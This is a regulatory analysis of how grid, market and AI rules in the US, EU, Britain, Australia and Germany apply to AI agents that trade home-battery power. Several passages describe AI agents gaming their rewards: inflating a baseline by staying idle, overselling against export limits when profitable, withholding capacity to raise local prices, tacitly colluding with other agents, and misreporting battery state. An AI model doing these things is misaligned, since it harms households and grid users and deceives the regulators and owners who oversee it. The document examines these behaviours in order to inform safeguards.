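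In a neighbourhood auction that clears all its bids together every 15 minutes, faster bidding brings no advantage, but a flood of orders could still keep other people's bids from arriving before the deadline. The risk is greater where small computers in the meters check every order, as in Walenstadt. A limit on the number of orders per household would barely affect honest users, since a home battery needs only a few bids in each interval.

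Fines may not deter large traders. In the year to March 2026, published fines under REMIT, the EU's law against manipulation of wholesale energy markets, came to just over €1.2 million. ACER had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of June, though these are not limited to trading by bots.

### An extreme bid and a false reduction

Futugrid was fined over a single bid of −€9,999 per megawatt-hour in a balancing market, where a grid operator buys last-minute changes in production or consumption. When a company offers to absorb power at a negative price, the operator pays the company to take it. At Futugrid's price, a 1-megawatt battery that charged for 15 minutes would earn about €2,500 and keep the electricity.

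An extremely high offer has no effect while cheaper offers are available. When they run out, the operator may have to accept it, and if the market has a single clearing price, every other accepted seller is paid that price too. Programmers can cause this by accident if they design an agent to submit an extreme price when it doesn't want to be chosen, because that price is still a valid offer.

Another way to cheat is to sell a reduction in demand that never happens. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, found a case of this at Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine that normally generated much of its own electricity. New England's grid operator paid large customers to buy less power than a baseline calculated from their recent purchases. According to FERC's 2013 order, the mill ran its own generator less than usual while the operator was measuring the baseline, and bought more power from the grid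 instead. It then resumed its normal generation and collected payments for the difference. Under a settlement, the mill agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

A home battery could do the same thing on a small scale. Suppose a house uses 3 kilowatts every evening and its battery normally supplies 2, so the house draws 1 kilowatt from the grid. If the battery stays idle during the week when the platform measures the baseline, the baseline is 3 kilowatts. When the battery starts working again, the platform pays for a 2-kilowatt reduction, although the load on the street's transformer is the same as before the scheme began.

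People had to plan the mill's scheme, but a learning agent whose reward includes the payment could find the same trick by trial and error, and its owner might never know. A meter on the battery would expose the trick by showing that the battery had stopped discharging during the baseline week.

### What carries over to a neighbourhood

Local markets share the conditions that made coordination possible in Australia, often in a stronger form. RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, lists transmission congestion among the conditions that make the national market open to manipulation by AI. Similarly, a transformer at full capacity can leave a street with only a few sellers. If the street has four charged batteries and two use the same supplier's software, that supplier controls half the relevant capacity, or all of it if a builder installed the same battery in every house.

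The 30% threshold does not apply to a peer-to-peer market on a single street. In the Australian market, gas and hydro plants compete with the batteries, but a street may have no other source of flexible power. One battery that withholds power could then raise the price by much more than $2.70 per megawatt-hour, which is only about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

The retail price limits the damage, as it did in the simulated auction with language models. Even when there are few sellers, no household will pay a neighbour more than its retailer charges. In Queensland, the feed-in tariff is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour and the peak retail price is 25.6 cents. If sellers took the whole margin between them instead of half, a household that buys 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year from its neighbours would pay about $146 more a year. A bid like Futugrid's, at almost €10 per kilowatt-hour, would find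 no buyer.

This ceiling protects households better than it protects the grid. If the distribution operator pays batteries to relieve an overloaded transformer, buying from a retailer does not help because that electricity comes through the same transformer. The operator may pay up to the cost of its next-best option, such as hiring a generator or cutting off customers. If the retail tariff follows the wholesale price, the ceiling also rises whenever the wholesale price does. Withholding battery power leaves the transformer just as overloaded whether the aim is to keep the price at 25 cents or to get €10.

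A local platform could clear the market again with a changed bid more easily than Eschenbaum did, since it holds all the bids and its matching rule is simple, but finding enough cases would be harder. If a street with four batteries is congested for 100 hours a year, a 15-minute market produces 1,600 cases a year. Eschenbaum had 15,882, so one street would need about ten years to produce as many. A regulator would have to combine data from many streets, and could do so only if each platform recorded which company's software had made each bid.

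## Grid rules on devices, aggregators and large loads

A distribution operator can often limit how much power a battery sends to the local grid, though it usually can't make the owner sell. Its authority comes from connection agreements, product rules and technical standards, most of which engineers and regulators wrote without trading agents in mind. These rules apply to the device, the company that sells it or the aggregator that controls it, but not directly to the bidding agent. The grid therefore relies on equipment that blocks unsafe commands from a badly programmed agent.

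### Why home batteries fall outside NERC's standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them, and either body can enforce them. They apply mainly to the high-voltage grid and the power stations connected to it. NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)* sets the boundary at 100 kilovolts, hundreds of times the voltage in a home, and excludes local distribution lines. A single generator connected at that level counts if its rating exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (about 20 megawatts for a battery), and a plant with several units counts if their combined rating exceeds 75 megavolt-amperes.

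A 5-kilowatt battery is 4,000 times too small to meet the definition on its own. Fifteen thousand of them total 75 megawatts, but even a larger fleet would normally fall outside the definition. Small units count together only if they reach the main grid through a system built mainly to carry their output to a common point, like the cables inside a wind farm. The wires on a residential street are built to serve customers, so batteries connected through them would not normally be counted together.

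NERC has since extended its standards to smaller commercial solar, wind and battery plants, but not to home batteries. The new category covers plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Several standards became enforceable for these plants on 15 May 2026, according to Graftaas's *Upcoming Category 2 IBR Compliance Requirements*. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC and its regional bodies have processed the registration of every owner they identified.

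### Data centres of 50 megawatts or more

Large data centres have also been outside NERC's registration system, although groups of them have repeatedly disconnected from the grid at the same time. NERC (2026) prepared an alert with recommended actions as a stopgap while it wrote binding standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued in July, set the year-end deadline for the first standards and requires NERC to file a work plan for the next set by 1 March 2027.

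The proposed standards cover sites that consist mainly of computing equipment, draw 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes the August drafts:

- **CLO-001** requires grid companies to study a site before it connects. The owner must supply data for a model of the site, including the settings that determine when it disconnects and how it recovers, and update the data at least every 13 months.
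- **CLO-002** requires the site to share operating data and obey grid operators' instructions. Its staff must have a way to talk to the grid's control room.
- **CLO-003** requires recorders that show when circuit breakers opened and what the voltage and current were during a fault. It also requires a process for setting the site's protective equipment.

The drafts do not require a data centre to stay connected through a brief fault, although that requirement would have been the most direct remedy for the recorded disturbances. NERC is leaving it to later standards.

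NERC's first set of reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads passed its final industry ballot in October (Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). It still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators at that point (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards will not be enforceable until FERC approves them.

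PJM's proposal would require data centres and similar loads of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through defined disturbances in voltage and frequency. PJM (2026) has asked for the rule to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to show compliance before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of such load and expects up to 30,000 more by 2030. It plans to work on limits to how fast these sites may change their demand, but the current proposal includes none.

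Ten thousand 5-kilowatt home batteries also add up to 50 megawatts, and a single aggregator can control them all. They would fall outside the proposed standards because a battery fleet is not a computing site. NERC's rules could therefore cover a large data centre that hosted the fleet's bidding agents, because of the power its servers use, but would not cover the batteries those agents control.

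### What an inverter must do by itself

For American homes, the most important technical standard is IEEE 1547, which the engineering association IEEE wrote for solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. It is voluntary until a regulator or utility makes it a condition of connecting to the grid, which usually takes action by a state commission, as NREL's *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018* points out. A household must then install a compliant inverter, and manufacturers get their products certified against a matching test standard.

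The 2003 version of IEEE Standard 1547 had the same flaw as Germany's 50.2-hertz rule. *Revision of IEEE Standard 1547* (Walling, 2017) reports that it required small generators to disconnect during a disturbance, never required them to stay connected, and set quite sensitive voltage and frequency thresholds. The 2018 version requires devices to ride through a disturbance, which means staying connected for a minimum time before they may disconnect.

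There are three categories of ride-through. Slides from the generator maker Cat Electric Power list the voltage requirements for Category III, which suits inverters. For a 120-volt supply they work out as follows:

| Voltage | What a Category III inverter must do |
|---|---|
| Above 144 | Stop supplying power within 0.16 seconds |
| 132 to 144 | Pause almost instantly, but stay ready to resume for at least 12 seconds |
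| 105.6 to 132 | Run normally |
| 84 to 105.6 | Keep supplying power for at least 20 seconds |
| 60 to 84 | Keep supplying power for at least 10 seconds |
| Below 60 | Pause almost instantly, but stay ready to resume for at least 1 second |

If the voltage drops to 96 volts, a Category III inverter must stay connected for at least 20 seconds, and a Category II inverter for only about 4.3 seconds. The operators of the main grid prefer devices to stay connected, but a local utility may want them to disconnect quickly so that they don't keep a damaged line live. *Decision Options Matrix for IEEE 1547-2018 Adoption* (2022), a guide from the non-profit IREC, explains that because of this conflict, the standard leaves oversight of the choice of category to the authority that governs connections, often the state utility commission.

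If a street loses its link to the main grid, its inverters must stop within two seconds, mainly to protect people working on the line.

After a disconnection, an inverter must wait until voltage and frequency have stayed within a normal range for a set time, five minutes by default. It then raises its output gradually over another five minutes. A thousand 5-kilowatt batteries set to full output would therefore supply nothing for the first five minutes and then add about 1 megawatt a minute, instead of 5 megawatts at once. On small sites the inverter may use a random delay in place of the gradual increase.

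These limits apply to devices that supply power. An electric heater or an ordinary car charger can return at full load as soon as the voltage does, so IEEE 1547 does little about the surge in demand that follows a power cut. A price change does not trigger the gradual return either, so a battery already in service can switch from charging to discharging about as fast as its electronics allow. An inverter that rides through a fault will still stop if its agent instructs it to stop selling.

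According to NREL, the 2018 version of the standard also requires devices to be able to reduce their output on external command and to shut down within two seconds of losing permission to run. A utility can use these functions only if it has a communication link to the device, and the standard does not require the utility to build one. If the battery maker's cloud service sends both trading commands and new safety settings over the same link, a fault or an intruder in that service could affect both.

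### Aggregators under FERC Order 2222

FERC Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional grid operators in the United States to let aggregators sell the combined output of small devices, such as home batteries, in wholesale markets. Operators must accept groups as small as 100 kilowatts, or 20 home batteries. The order does not apply to sales between neighbours on a local platform.

The distribution operator may review the devices for up to 60 days before they can take part. It checks whether they are eligible, whether another programme already pays them for the same service, and whether their participation would put the local grid at significant risk. The review covers the devices and their location but not the aggregator's bidding software, and an update to that software would not normally trigger a new review.

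On the day, the regional operator tells the aggregator how much power to deliver, and the aggregator divides the task among its batteries. The distribution operator can override that dispatch when necessary to keep the local grid safe. Suppose the regional operator calls for 100 kilowatts, which the aggregator splits equally among 20 batteries, and eight of them are on a street whose transformer is close to its limit. The distribution operator can stop those eight, which leaves 60 kilowatts.

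The aggregator may then have to pay for the missing 40. Order 2222 requires regional operators to apply their usual penalties for non-delivery even when an override caused the shortfall. This gives aggregators a reason to learn which streets have congested lines and to offer less than their batteries can supply. It may also discourage them from signing up households on weak feeders, where extra storage could be most useful.

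Regional operators have been slow to implement the order. California's rules took effect in November 2024. Under the schedules in place in 2025, New England's were due to follow on 1 November 2026 and New York's by the end of 2026. PJM had postponed its start from 2026 to February 2028, and MISO, the Midwest's operator, did not plan to comply fully until June 2029. Given these delays, the later dates are best read as targets.

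Even then, many households won't be able to take part. Customers of small utilities can join only if their local regulator allows it. In 2023, FERC also let New York's grid operator exclude any device smaller than 10 kilowatts, which rules out a typical home battery.

### The random delay in British car chargers

Britain has the clearest example of a rule that stops devices from switching together. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 apply to most new chargers for homes and workplaces. To make demand more stable, a charger must wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. A remote command must be able to extend that maximum to 30 minutes.

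If 100,000 chargers at 7.4 kilowatts responded to the same low price in the same second, demand would jump by 740 megawatts. With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, it would rise by 74 megawatts a minute. Raising the maximum delay to 30 minutes would slow the rise to about 25 megawatts a minute.

The duty falls on the company that sells the charger. The owner can skip the delay on a particular occasion, for example to charge before an urgent trip, and the regulations allow for services that need a charger to respond quickly to help the grid. If trading software could skip the delay in the owner's name every time, the rule would lose its effect. The regulations don't cover home batteries, although a battery that switches from charging to discharging can cause a bigger change than one of these chargers.

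The British government also plans to license companies that remotely control devices for households and small businesses. The Energy Act 2023 gave it the power to create such a licence, which the energy regulator, Ofgem, would oversee. The licence would be more likely to cover an aggregator or a supplier of trading agents than a household that runs its own software.

A separate cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025, covers firms that control at least 300 megawatts of load through smart devices. That is about 40,500 car chargers or 60,000 home batteries. The threshold makes sense for protecting the national grid, but a company far below it, with 500 batteries in one town, could still overload local transformers.

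### Export limits and emergency controls in Australia

In Australia, operating envelopes are legally binding mainly through state rules and the agreement each household signs when it connects to the grid. Since July 2023, South Australia has required new and upgraded solar systems to be able to receive changing export limits. Customers of the state's distribution operator can usually choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts and a flexible one of up to 10 kilowatts.

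The flexible limit applies where the home meets the grid, so it covers solar panels and a battery together. An agent can decide which of them supplies the permitted power, but it doesn't get a separate limit for each. If the house loses its internet connection, the limit drops to a low default, typically 1.5 kilowatts. This is safer than keeping the last limit in force, because conditions on the feeder may have changed since the operator sent it.

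The emergency controls are for mild, sunny days, when rooftop solar can supply so much of a state's demand that too few large power stations are running to keep the grid stable. The market operator, AEMO, can then order a reduction in solar output, and the distribution companies pass the command on to individual systems. South Australia has required new systems to have a remote disconnection arrangement since September 2020. Victoria has required an emergency control on new systems of up to 200 kilowatts since October 2024.

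In such an emergency, the inverter will cut the output of a household's panels even if the household's agent sold that output an hour earlier. If the agent then discharged the battery to replace the lost solar power and honour the sale, it could undo part of the reduction, unless the emergency command covered the whole connection and not just the panels.

### The German minimum of 4.2 kilowatts

Under section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act, as the federal regulator has applied it since January 2024, a distribution operator may reduce the power drawn by large household devices when its local grid is at risk of overload. The rule covers car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and battery charging above 4.2 kilowatts. The operator must still let each device draw at least 4.2 kilowatts. In exchange for these reductions, the household pays lower network charges, and the operator may no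 longer refuse or delay connecting the device because the local grid is short of capacity.

If one energy manager controls several devices, the operator sets a single limit for all of them. For homes without very large heat pumps or air conditioners, the lowest limit it may set is

P_min = 4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kilowatts

n is the number of devices, and g is a factor that reflects how rarely they all run at full power together. It is 0.8 for two devices and 0.75 for three. A home with a car charger and a battery is entitled to at least 4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 7.56 kilowatts. Its agent may give all of that power to the car or split it between the car and the battery. The devices can also use additional power from the home's own solar panels, and the limit does not apply to lights, cookers and other ordinary appliances.

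This division of labour between operator and agent is close to ideal, because the operator decides how much power the street can carry and the agent decides which device needs it most. But the rule limits only what a home draws from the grid, so it doesn't stop a battery from selling too much power at noon. A law of February 2025 covers part of that problem. It limits most new small solar systems to feeding in 60% of their rated output until they have a smart meter and a remote control. Until then, a 10-kilowatt system may export at most 6 kilowatts.

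### The European network codes

Since 2019, an EU regulation on grid connection has set minimum requirements for new generators as small as 0.8 kilowatts. They must reduce their output gradually when the frequency is too high, and have a port through which an operator can stop them within five seconds. These requirements reflect lessons from the 50.2-hertz problem. But the regulation exempts all storage except pumped hydropower, so national connection rules apply to home batteries instead. ACER has recommended including batteries and electric vehicles in a revision.

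A planned network code on demand response would add common rules for aggregators and make their duties clearer. ACER sent its draft to the European Commission in March 2025, and the code has no legal force until the Commission adopts it. The draft covers how aggregators qualify to sell grid services, how local operators buy those services to relieve congestion, and how local and national operators coordinate so that neither activates a battery in a way that overloads the other's lines. It is mainly a market code and would not put a physical limit on each household's battery.

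### Who can override whom

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Who can override whom | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547, where adopted | Abnormal voltage or frequency | Stay connected for a set time, then disconnect, and return gradually | The inverter's protection overrides the agent and aggregator | Device |
| FERC Order 2222 | Risk to the local grid | Stop or reduce a delivery | Distribution operator overrides the regional operator's dispatch | Aggregator |
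| British charger regulations | Start of charging or change of rate | Wait up to 10 minutes | Owner can skip the delay | Device, through its seller |
| South Australian flexible limits | Limited capacity on the network | Cap exports | Distribution operator overrides the agent | Device, through the connection agreement |
| Australian emergency controls | Too much solar power for the state's grid | Reduce or stop solar output | AEMO and distribution operator override the agent | Device |
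| German section 14a | Risk of local overload | Reduce demand, but not below 4.2 kW | Distribution operator overrides the agent | Device |
| EU generator rules (most storage exempt) | High frequency or an operator's signal | Reduce or stop output | Inverter and operator override the agent | Device |
| NERC's proposed data-centre standards | Grid operator's instruction | Follow the instruction | Grid operator overrides the site's operator | Sites of 50 MW or more, not households |

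Most of the rules for households leave the final decision to the device or the distribution operator. The British delay is the exception, because the person whose agent is trying to charge immediately can cancel it.

The rules also differ widely between countries. A British charger waits before it responds to a price, but an American inverter may respond immediately. A German grid operator can reduce a battery's charging but doesn't have the same right over its discharging, while a South Australian operator can cap exports. A company that sells the same trading agent in all these markets can't assume that a safeguard in one exists in the others.

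### A sale of 8 kilowatts against a limit of 5

Suppose an agent sells 8 kilowatts from a home battery for one hour, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The distribution operator limits exports to 5 kilowatts for that hour, and the house is using 1 kilowatt.

The home's controller enforces the limit at the house's connection to the grid. The battery discharges at 6 kilowatts, of which 1 runs the house and 5 go to the grid. After an hour, the seller has delivered 5 of the 8 kilowatt-hours it sold, and other power stations have supplied the missing 3.

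Enforcing the limit settles what happens on the wires, but not who pays. That depends on the contract and on the market's rules for imbalances. If the buyer's retailer charges 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and the grid's price for imbalances is 40 cents, the same shortfall can have four outcomes:

| Arrangement | Seller keeps | Buyer pays in total | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform pays only for measured delivery | 75 cents | 150 cents | Buyer, who pays 30 cents more than agreed |
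| Seller must compensate the buyer | 45 cents | 120 cents | Seller |
| Seller pays the imbalance price | 0 cents | 120 cents | Seller |
| Seller's supplier covers imbalances for a flat fee | 120 cents | 120 cents | Supplier, which pays 120 cents |

The third arrangement is closest to the EU's default rule on imbalances. In this example, it leaves the seller with no income. But if the imbalance price were only 5 cents, the seller would keep 105 cents, more than the 75 it would have earned by selling just the 5 kilowatt-hours it could deliver. An agent that learns from its profits could discover that overselling is profitable on days when the grid has plenty of power.

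The fourth arrangement rewards overselling every time, because the seller gets paid for 8 kilowatt-hours and still has 3 of them in the battery to sell again. A supplier offering such a contract would have to check promised sales against the export limit, or exclude shortfalls that the agent could have foreseen.

If the operator published the 5-kilowatt limit before the auction, the agent or its platform should have accounted for it. If the operator cut the limit after the sale, the agent made no mistake, but the household may still bear the loss. Connection agreements for flexible exports generally don't promise compensation when the limit falls, and an aggregator selling under Order 2222 would face the usual penalty.

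The most dangerous outcome occurs when the controller is faulty and all 8 kilowatts flow into the street. The meter records full delivery, and the seller collects the full $1.20. Ten such homes would exceed their limits by 30 kilowatts, yet the platform's accounts would look normal. A platform that read each home's limit before matching bids would have sold only 5 kilowatts from each, but none of the rules in the table requires a peer-to-peer platform to do that.

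## Market and AI rules on bidding software

A distribution operator can stop a battery from exporting without knowing anything about the software that sold the power. Market law regulates the person who trades through that software. Europe's main rule is Article 5a of REMIT, which took effect in May 2024. It sets conditions for algorithmic trading in wholesale energy products, so its application to peer-to-peer trading depends largely on whether the trades count as wholesale.

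### What Article 5a requires

The European Union defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. The software doesn't have to learn, so a formula as simple as the one in the Olympic Peninsula thermostats would count if it traded in a wholesale market. Software that only forwards orders or processes completed trades would not.

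According to ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024), companies must declare software from an outside supplier, however simple it is. They don't have to declare a signal generator, which suggests a trade for a person to check and place. An app that recommends a price and waits for its owner to tap "accept" would therefore probably not have to be declared, even if the owner accepts every recommendation without reading it.

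A market participant that uses algorithmic trading must:

- keep its trading systems resilient, with enough capacity for the orders they handle
- set trading thresholds and limits
- prevent erroneous orders and anything else that could contribute to a disorderly market
- plan for a failure of the system
- test the system fully and monitor it
- notify its national regulator and ACER
- keep records for five years

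The national regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategies, the limits, the main controls and the tests. The law requires only that controls suit the business, and sets no numbers. For example, an aggregator running 1,000 home batteries, each able to deliver 5 kilowatts and store 10 kilowatt-hours, can sell at most 5 megawatts at a time and 10 megawatt-hours before recharging. A sensible control would block an order for 6 megawatts or for a third consecutive hour at full power.

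The testing requirement suits ordinary software better than a learning agent. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) states that AI systems cannot be fully tested or completely explained, and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. A company can still thoroughly test a small separate program that blocks every order above 5 megawatts, whatever the agent has learned. Using such a program is probably the most practical way to comply, although Article 5a doesn't require the limits to be separate from the agent.

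Article 5a also does not cover the local grid. An agent could place genuine orders within its limits, deliver everything it sold and still overload a transformer without breaching the article. The physical overrides described in the previous section have to prevent this.

### Declarations and identifiers

ACER collects more than 80 million transaction records a day, but cannot yet tell from them which algorithm placed an order. It relies on companies to declare that they use algorithmic trading, and the 671 that had done so by early 2026 were about 3% of the 21,169 on its register. But many registered companies hardly trade. ACER counted 2,812 participants active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026, so the declared share of active traders could be as high as 24%. ACER warns that failing to notify may itself be a breach.

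From 29 October 2027, reports of standard electricity trades must include a code for the algorithm that placed or concluded the transaction. According to ACER's *Open letter on the implications of Regulation (EU) 2026/256 on data reporting* (2026), the trader must supply the code if the marketplace doesn't already have it. The marketplace then reports it with the trade, normally within two working days.

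The codes should make it much easier to follow one company's algorithm over time, but whether they reveal shared software depends on how companies assign them. If 50 firms rent the same program and each gives it a different code, the data will appear to show 50 algorithms. The Australian study of battery bids was possible only because its author could find out which supplier's software most batteries used.

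More data will also require more automated analysis. In a poll at ACER's June 2026 workshop, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading calls for further automation of market surveillance, including the use of AI.

### Whom REMIT covers

REMIT does not treat a supply contract as a wholesale product if the buyer is a final customer with the capacity to consume less than 600 gigawatt-hours a year. A house that drew 20 kilowatts continuously would use about 175 megawatt-hours a year, roughly 1/3,400 of that threshold. So if a household sells solar power to a neighbour who uses it at home, Article 5a does not apply to either of them.

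Batteries make it less clear which trades count as wholesale. Suppose the neighbour's battery buys the solar power at noon for 12 cents and sells it at six for 25. In its 2026 letter, ACER takes the view that storage systems are not final consumers, because their purpose is to return electricity to the grid. On that reading, the noon purchase could be a wholesale product even though the household is a tiny customer. The letter is not binding and discusses storage in general terms, so a court might well treat the house and its battery as one final customer. The uncertainty is awkward because battery trades are the ones that change the flow through the street's transformer.

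Reporting rules are lighter for small sellers. If the units behind a supply contract have a combined capacity of 10 megawatts or less, the parties have to report it only when ACER asks, unless they traded on an organised marketplace. ACER applies the same threshold to batteries, and 2,000 home batteries at 5 kilowatts each would be exactly at the limit. Only traders with reportable transactions have to register.

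The duty to test and control trading software covers any "market participant", which REMIT defines to include anyone who places an order in a wholesale market, registered or not. In theory, a household whose battery trades there could have the same duty to test its software as a large trading company, even if the household isn't on any register. An unregistered household would also have no obvious place to send its notification, because market participants are supposed to notify the regulator that registered them.

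A peer-to-peer platform counts as an organised marketplace if several outside buyers and sellers can trade wholesale products on it. A platform where households sell solar power for immediate use does not qualify, but it might if a retailer started buying power there to resell. If it did qualify, the platform would have to report trades and orders to ACER and keep the data for five years. Article 5a would apply to the platform only if it also placed orders itself.

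If a platform's status is unclear and it isn't on ACER's list, which had 78 entries in early 2026, traders report their sales as private contracts and nobody reports the orders. ACER would then see the sales from each battery but not the offers priced too high to sell, and those offers are where withholding would show.

An aggregator that uses bidding software to sell in a wholesale market has all the duties listed above, even if it rents the software. The software supplier has none of them unless it also trades.

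How the aggregator connects its customers can change who counts as a trader. If it pools their batteries and bids for them, it is the only trader. If it lets each household's agent send orders straight to an exchange under the aggregator's trading code, this is direct electronic access under REMIT. The aggregator must then notify the regulator and keep records of its controls. ACER also says that those who trade through such access should register as market participants themselves, so switching to this design could mean that 500 customers each need to register.

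### Intent and the learning agent

Under REMIT, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, even if nobody meant to mislead. A trader accused of securing an artificial price has a defence if the trade was made for legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. It isn't clear how an owner would prove the reasons for a strategy that an agent found by trial and error.

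American federal law is harder to apply to such an agent. FERC adopted its anti-manipulation rule in Order No. 670 (2006), after Congress banned manipulation of wholesale electricity markets. To prove a breach, FERC has to show three things:

1. Someone used a fraudulent scheme, made a materially misleading statement or omission, or did something else that worked as a fraud.
2. They acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly.
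3. The conduct was connected with a transaction under FERC's authority.

The second requirement is harder to prove in the earlier example of a battery that stays idle to inflate the baseline for its owner's payments. If the owner programmed the battery to do this, the owner acted with intent. If the owner noticed the pattern and left the agent running, FERC could argue recklessness. But if the owner told the agent only to maximise income and never looked at what it did, FERC might be able to prove only carelessness, which does not meet the requirement.

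This gives owners a reason not to check what their agents are doing. A large company could hardly rely on ignorance for long, since running an agent with real money and no supervision might itself be reckless, but a household has a much better excuse. The rule's text does not mention algorithms or AI, and FERC's July 2026 order on data centres covers the power that computers draw from the grid, not how they trade.

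A second federal rule, which doesn't depend on intent, requires sellers that FERC allows to charge market-based rates to give accurate information to FERC, grid operators and market monitors. A seller that submits something false can defend itself by showing that it took due care to prevent the error. If a seller's agent reports a full battery as empty to keep it out of the market, the seller's liability depends on what it did to check the agent's reports, which is easier to investigate than a state of mind. The rule is less useful against an agent that asks too high a price, because an asking price is not a factual statement in the same way.

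### Bid caps and automatic mitigation

American wholesale markets also set limits on bids in advance, and the same limits apply whether a person or a program made the bid. Under FERC's Order No. 831 (2016), a seller in the regional markets may offer energy above $1,000 per megawatt-hour only if it can justify the cost, and no offer above $2,000 may set the market price.

Below the cap, grid operators replace bids that look like an abuse of market power. New York's operator compares each offer with a reference level for that generator. Outside congested areas, its usual test has two parts:

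1. Is the offer above the reference level by more than 300% or $100, whichever is lower?
2. Does the offer raise the market price by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower?

Suppose a generator's reference level is $40 and it offers $150. This exceeds the first limit of $140, so the operator clears the market again with the offer set to $40. If the price falls from $150 to $45, the original offer had raised it by $105. That is more than the $90 allowed, so the operator replaces the offer with the reference level.

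PJM looks at the number of sellers. When a line is congested, it tests whether the remaining suppliers could relieve the line without the supplier under test and the two largest others:

(total supply − supply of those three) / supply needed

If the result is below 1, PJM can hold the supplier to an offer based on its costs. On a street where a transformer needs 8 kilowatts of relief and four neighbours each have a 5-kilowatt battery, the result is (20 − 15) / 8 = 0.63, and all four fail. If a fifth neighbour has the same battery, the result rises to 1.25 and all five pass.

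A local platform could easily copy this test, which requires no proof of intent. But PJM's test counts suppliers by who controls the generation, so five separately owned batteries would pass even if they all ran the same bidding program. If the platform instead counted suppliers by bidding software, the five batteries would count as one seller and fail. The remedy is also less precise for batteries, because the platform would have to estimate their costs.

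None of these limits automatically applies to a sale between neighbours. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale sales, meaning sales for resale, and leaves retail sales to the states. A household that sells to a neighbour who uses the power makes a retail sale, while an aggregator that sells stored energy into PJM's market makes a wholesale sale. An agent that trades in both markets could still face the federal rule if its local trades were part of a scheme to manipulate the wholesale price. Otherwise, the safeguards depend on the state commission and the platform's terms.

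### Is a bidding agent a safety component?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The provider of such a system must, among other things, manage its risks, document it, record its operation and design it for human oversight.

Many bidding agents would fall outside the AI Act because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A two-line rule for operating a battery counts as algorithmic trading under REMIT but would probably not count as AI under the Act. A language model or an agent trained by reinforcement learning would count as AI.

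It is less clear whether such an agent is a safety component. The 2024 Act defines the term as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A lawyer could argue that an agent controlling thousands of batteries meets the second part, because a fault could damage a transformer or cut off power to someone's medical equipment. However, the preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. The provider's stated purpose also matters, and a bidding agent's purpose is normally to save or earn money.

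An ordinary household bidding agent therefore probably isn't high-risk, but a learned controller that disconnects batteries to protect a transformer probably is. Oddly, the law would then regulate the AI that restrains a trading agent more strictly than the agent itself. A product that both trades for profit and promises to keep the street's grid within its limits would be much harder to classify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

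These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now apply to safety components in electricity supply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products under certain EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It may be hard to tell when an agent that its supplier retrains every month has changed that much.

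### Ofgem's guidance

Great Britain has its own version of REMIT, without Article 5a. Ofgem relies on existing law and supplements it with guidance, which it published in May 2025 and revised in May 2026. The guidance creates no new duties, but Ofgem makes clear that a licensed company remains responsible when its AI breaks a rule, and that no organisation can outsource its responsibility to a software supplier.

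Ofgem warns that using AI in trading to fix bids or prices, or to exchange sensitive pricing information with competitors, could breach competition law. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. Ofgem says companies should test for such behaviour and keep an audit trail of the tests. This guidance is more specific than anything in Article 5a, but it doesn't settle how the law treats two agents that separately learn to keep prices high. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, and such a case may involve neither.

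Ofgem also covers physical risks, which European market law neglects. It lists battery control as a use of AI and warns that poor automation could damage equipment or cause inappropriate shutdowns with a cascading effect. It suggests remedies such as "wraparound systems and guardrails" that keep equipment in a safe state, which would include the interlocks described at the start.

In June 2026, Ofgem asked companies how they check that their AI works as intended. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists possible methods, including stress tests, attempts to make a system misbehave, independent audits and incident reports. It also proposes assessing how the whole system behaves under real conditions, not just how accurate a single model is. For a neighbourhood market, that would mean testing 1,000 copies of an agent together, since one copy could look safe when tested alone.

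In early discussions with the industry, Ofgem found little agreement on what counts as sufficient evidence, and few methods for monitoring AI in real time. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response* warns that companies' controls may not keep pace with their use of AI. The institute has an interest in the outcome because its members would carry out some of the extra checks, but its warning fits what Ofgem heard.

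Ofgem has since proposed good practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. The guidance would give companies a common standard without adding a legal duty to meet it.

### Who has which duty

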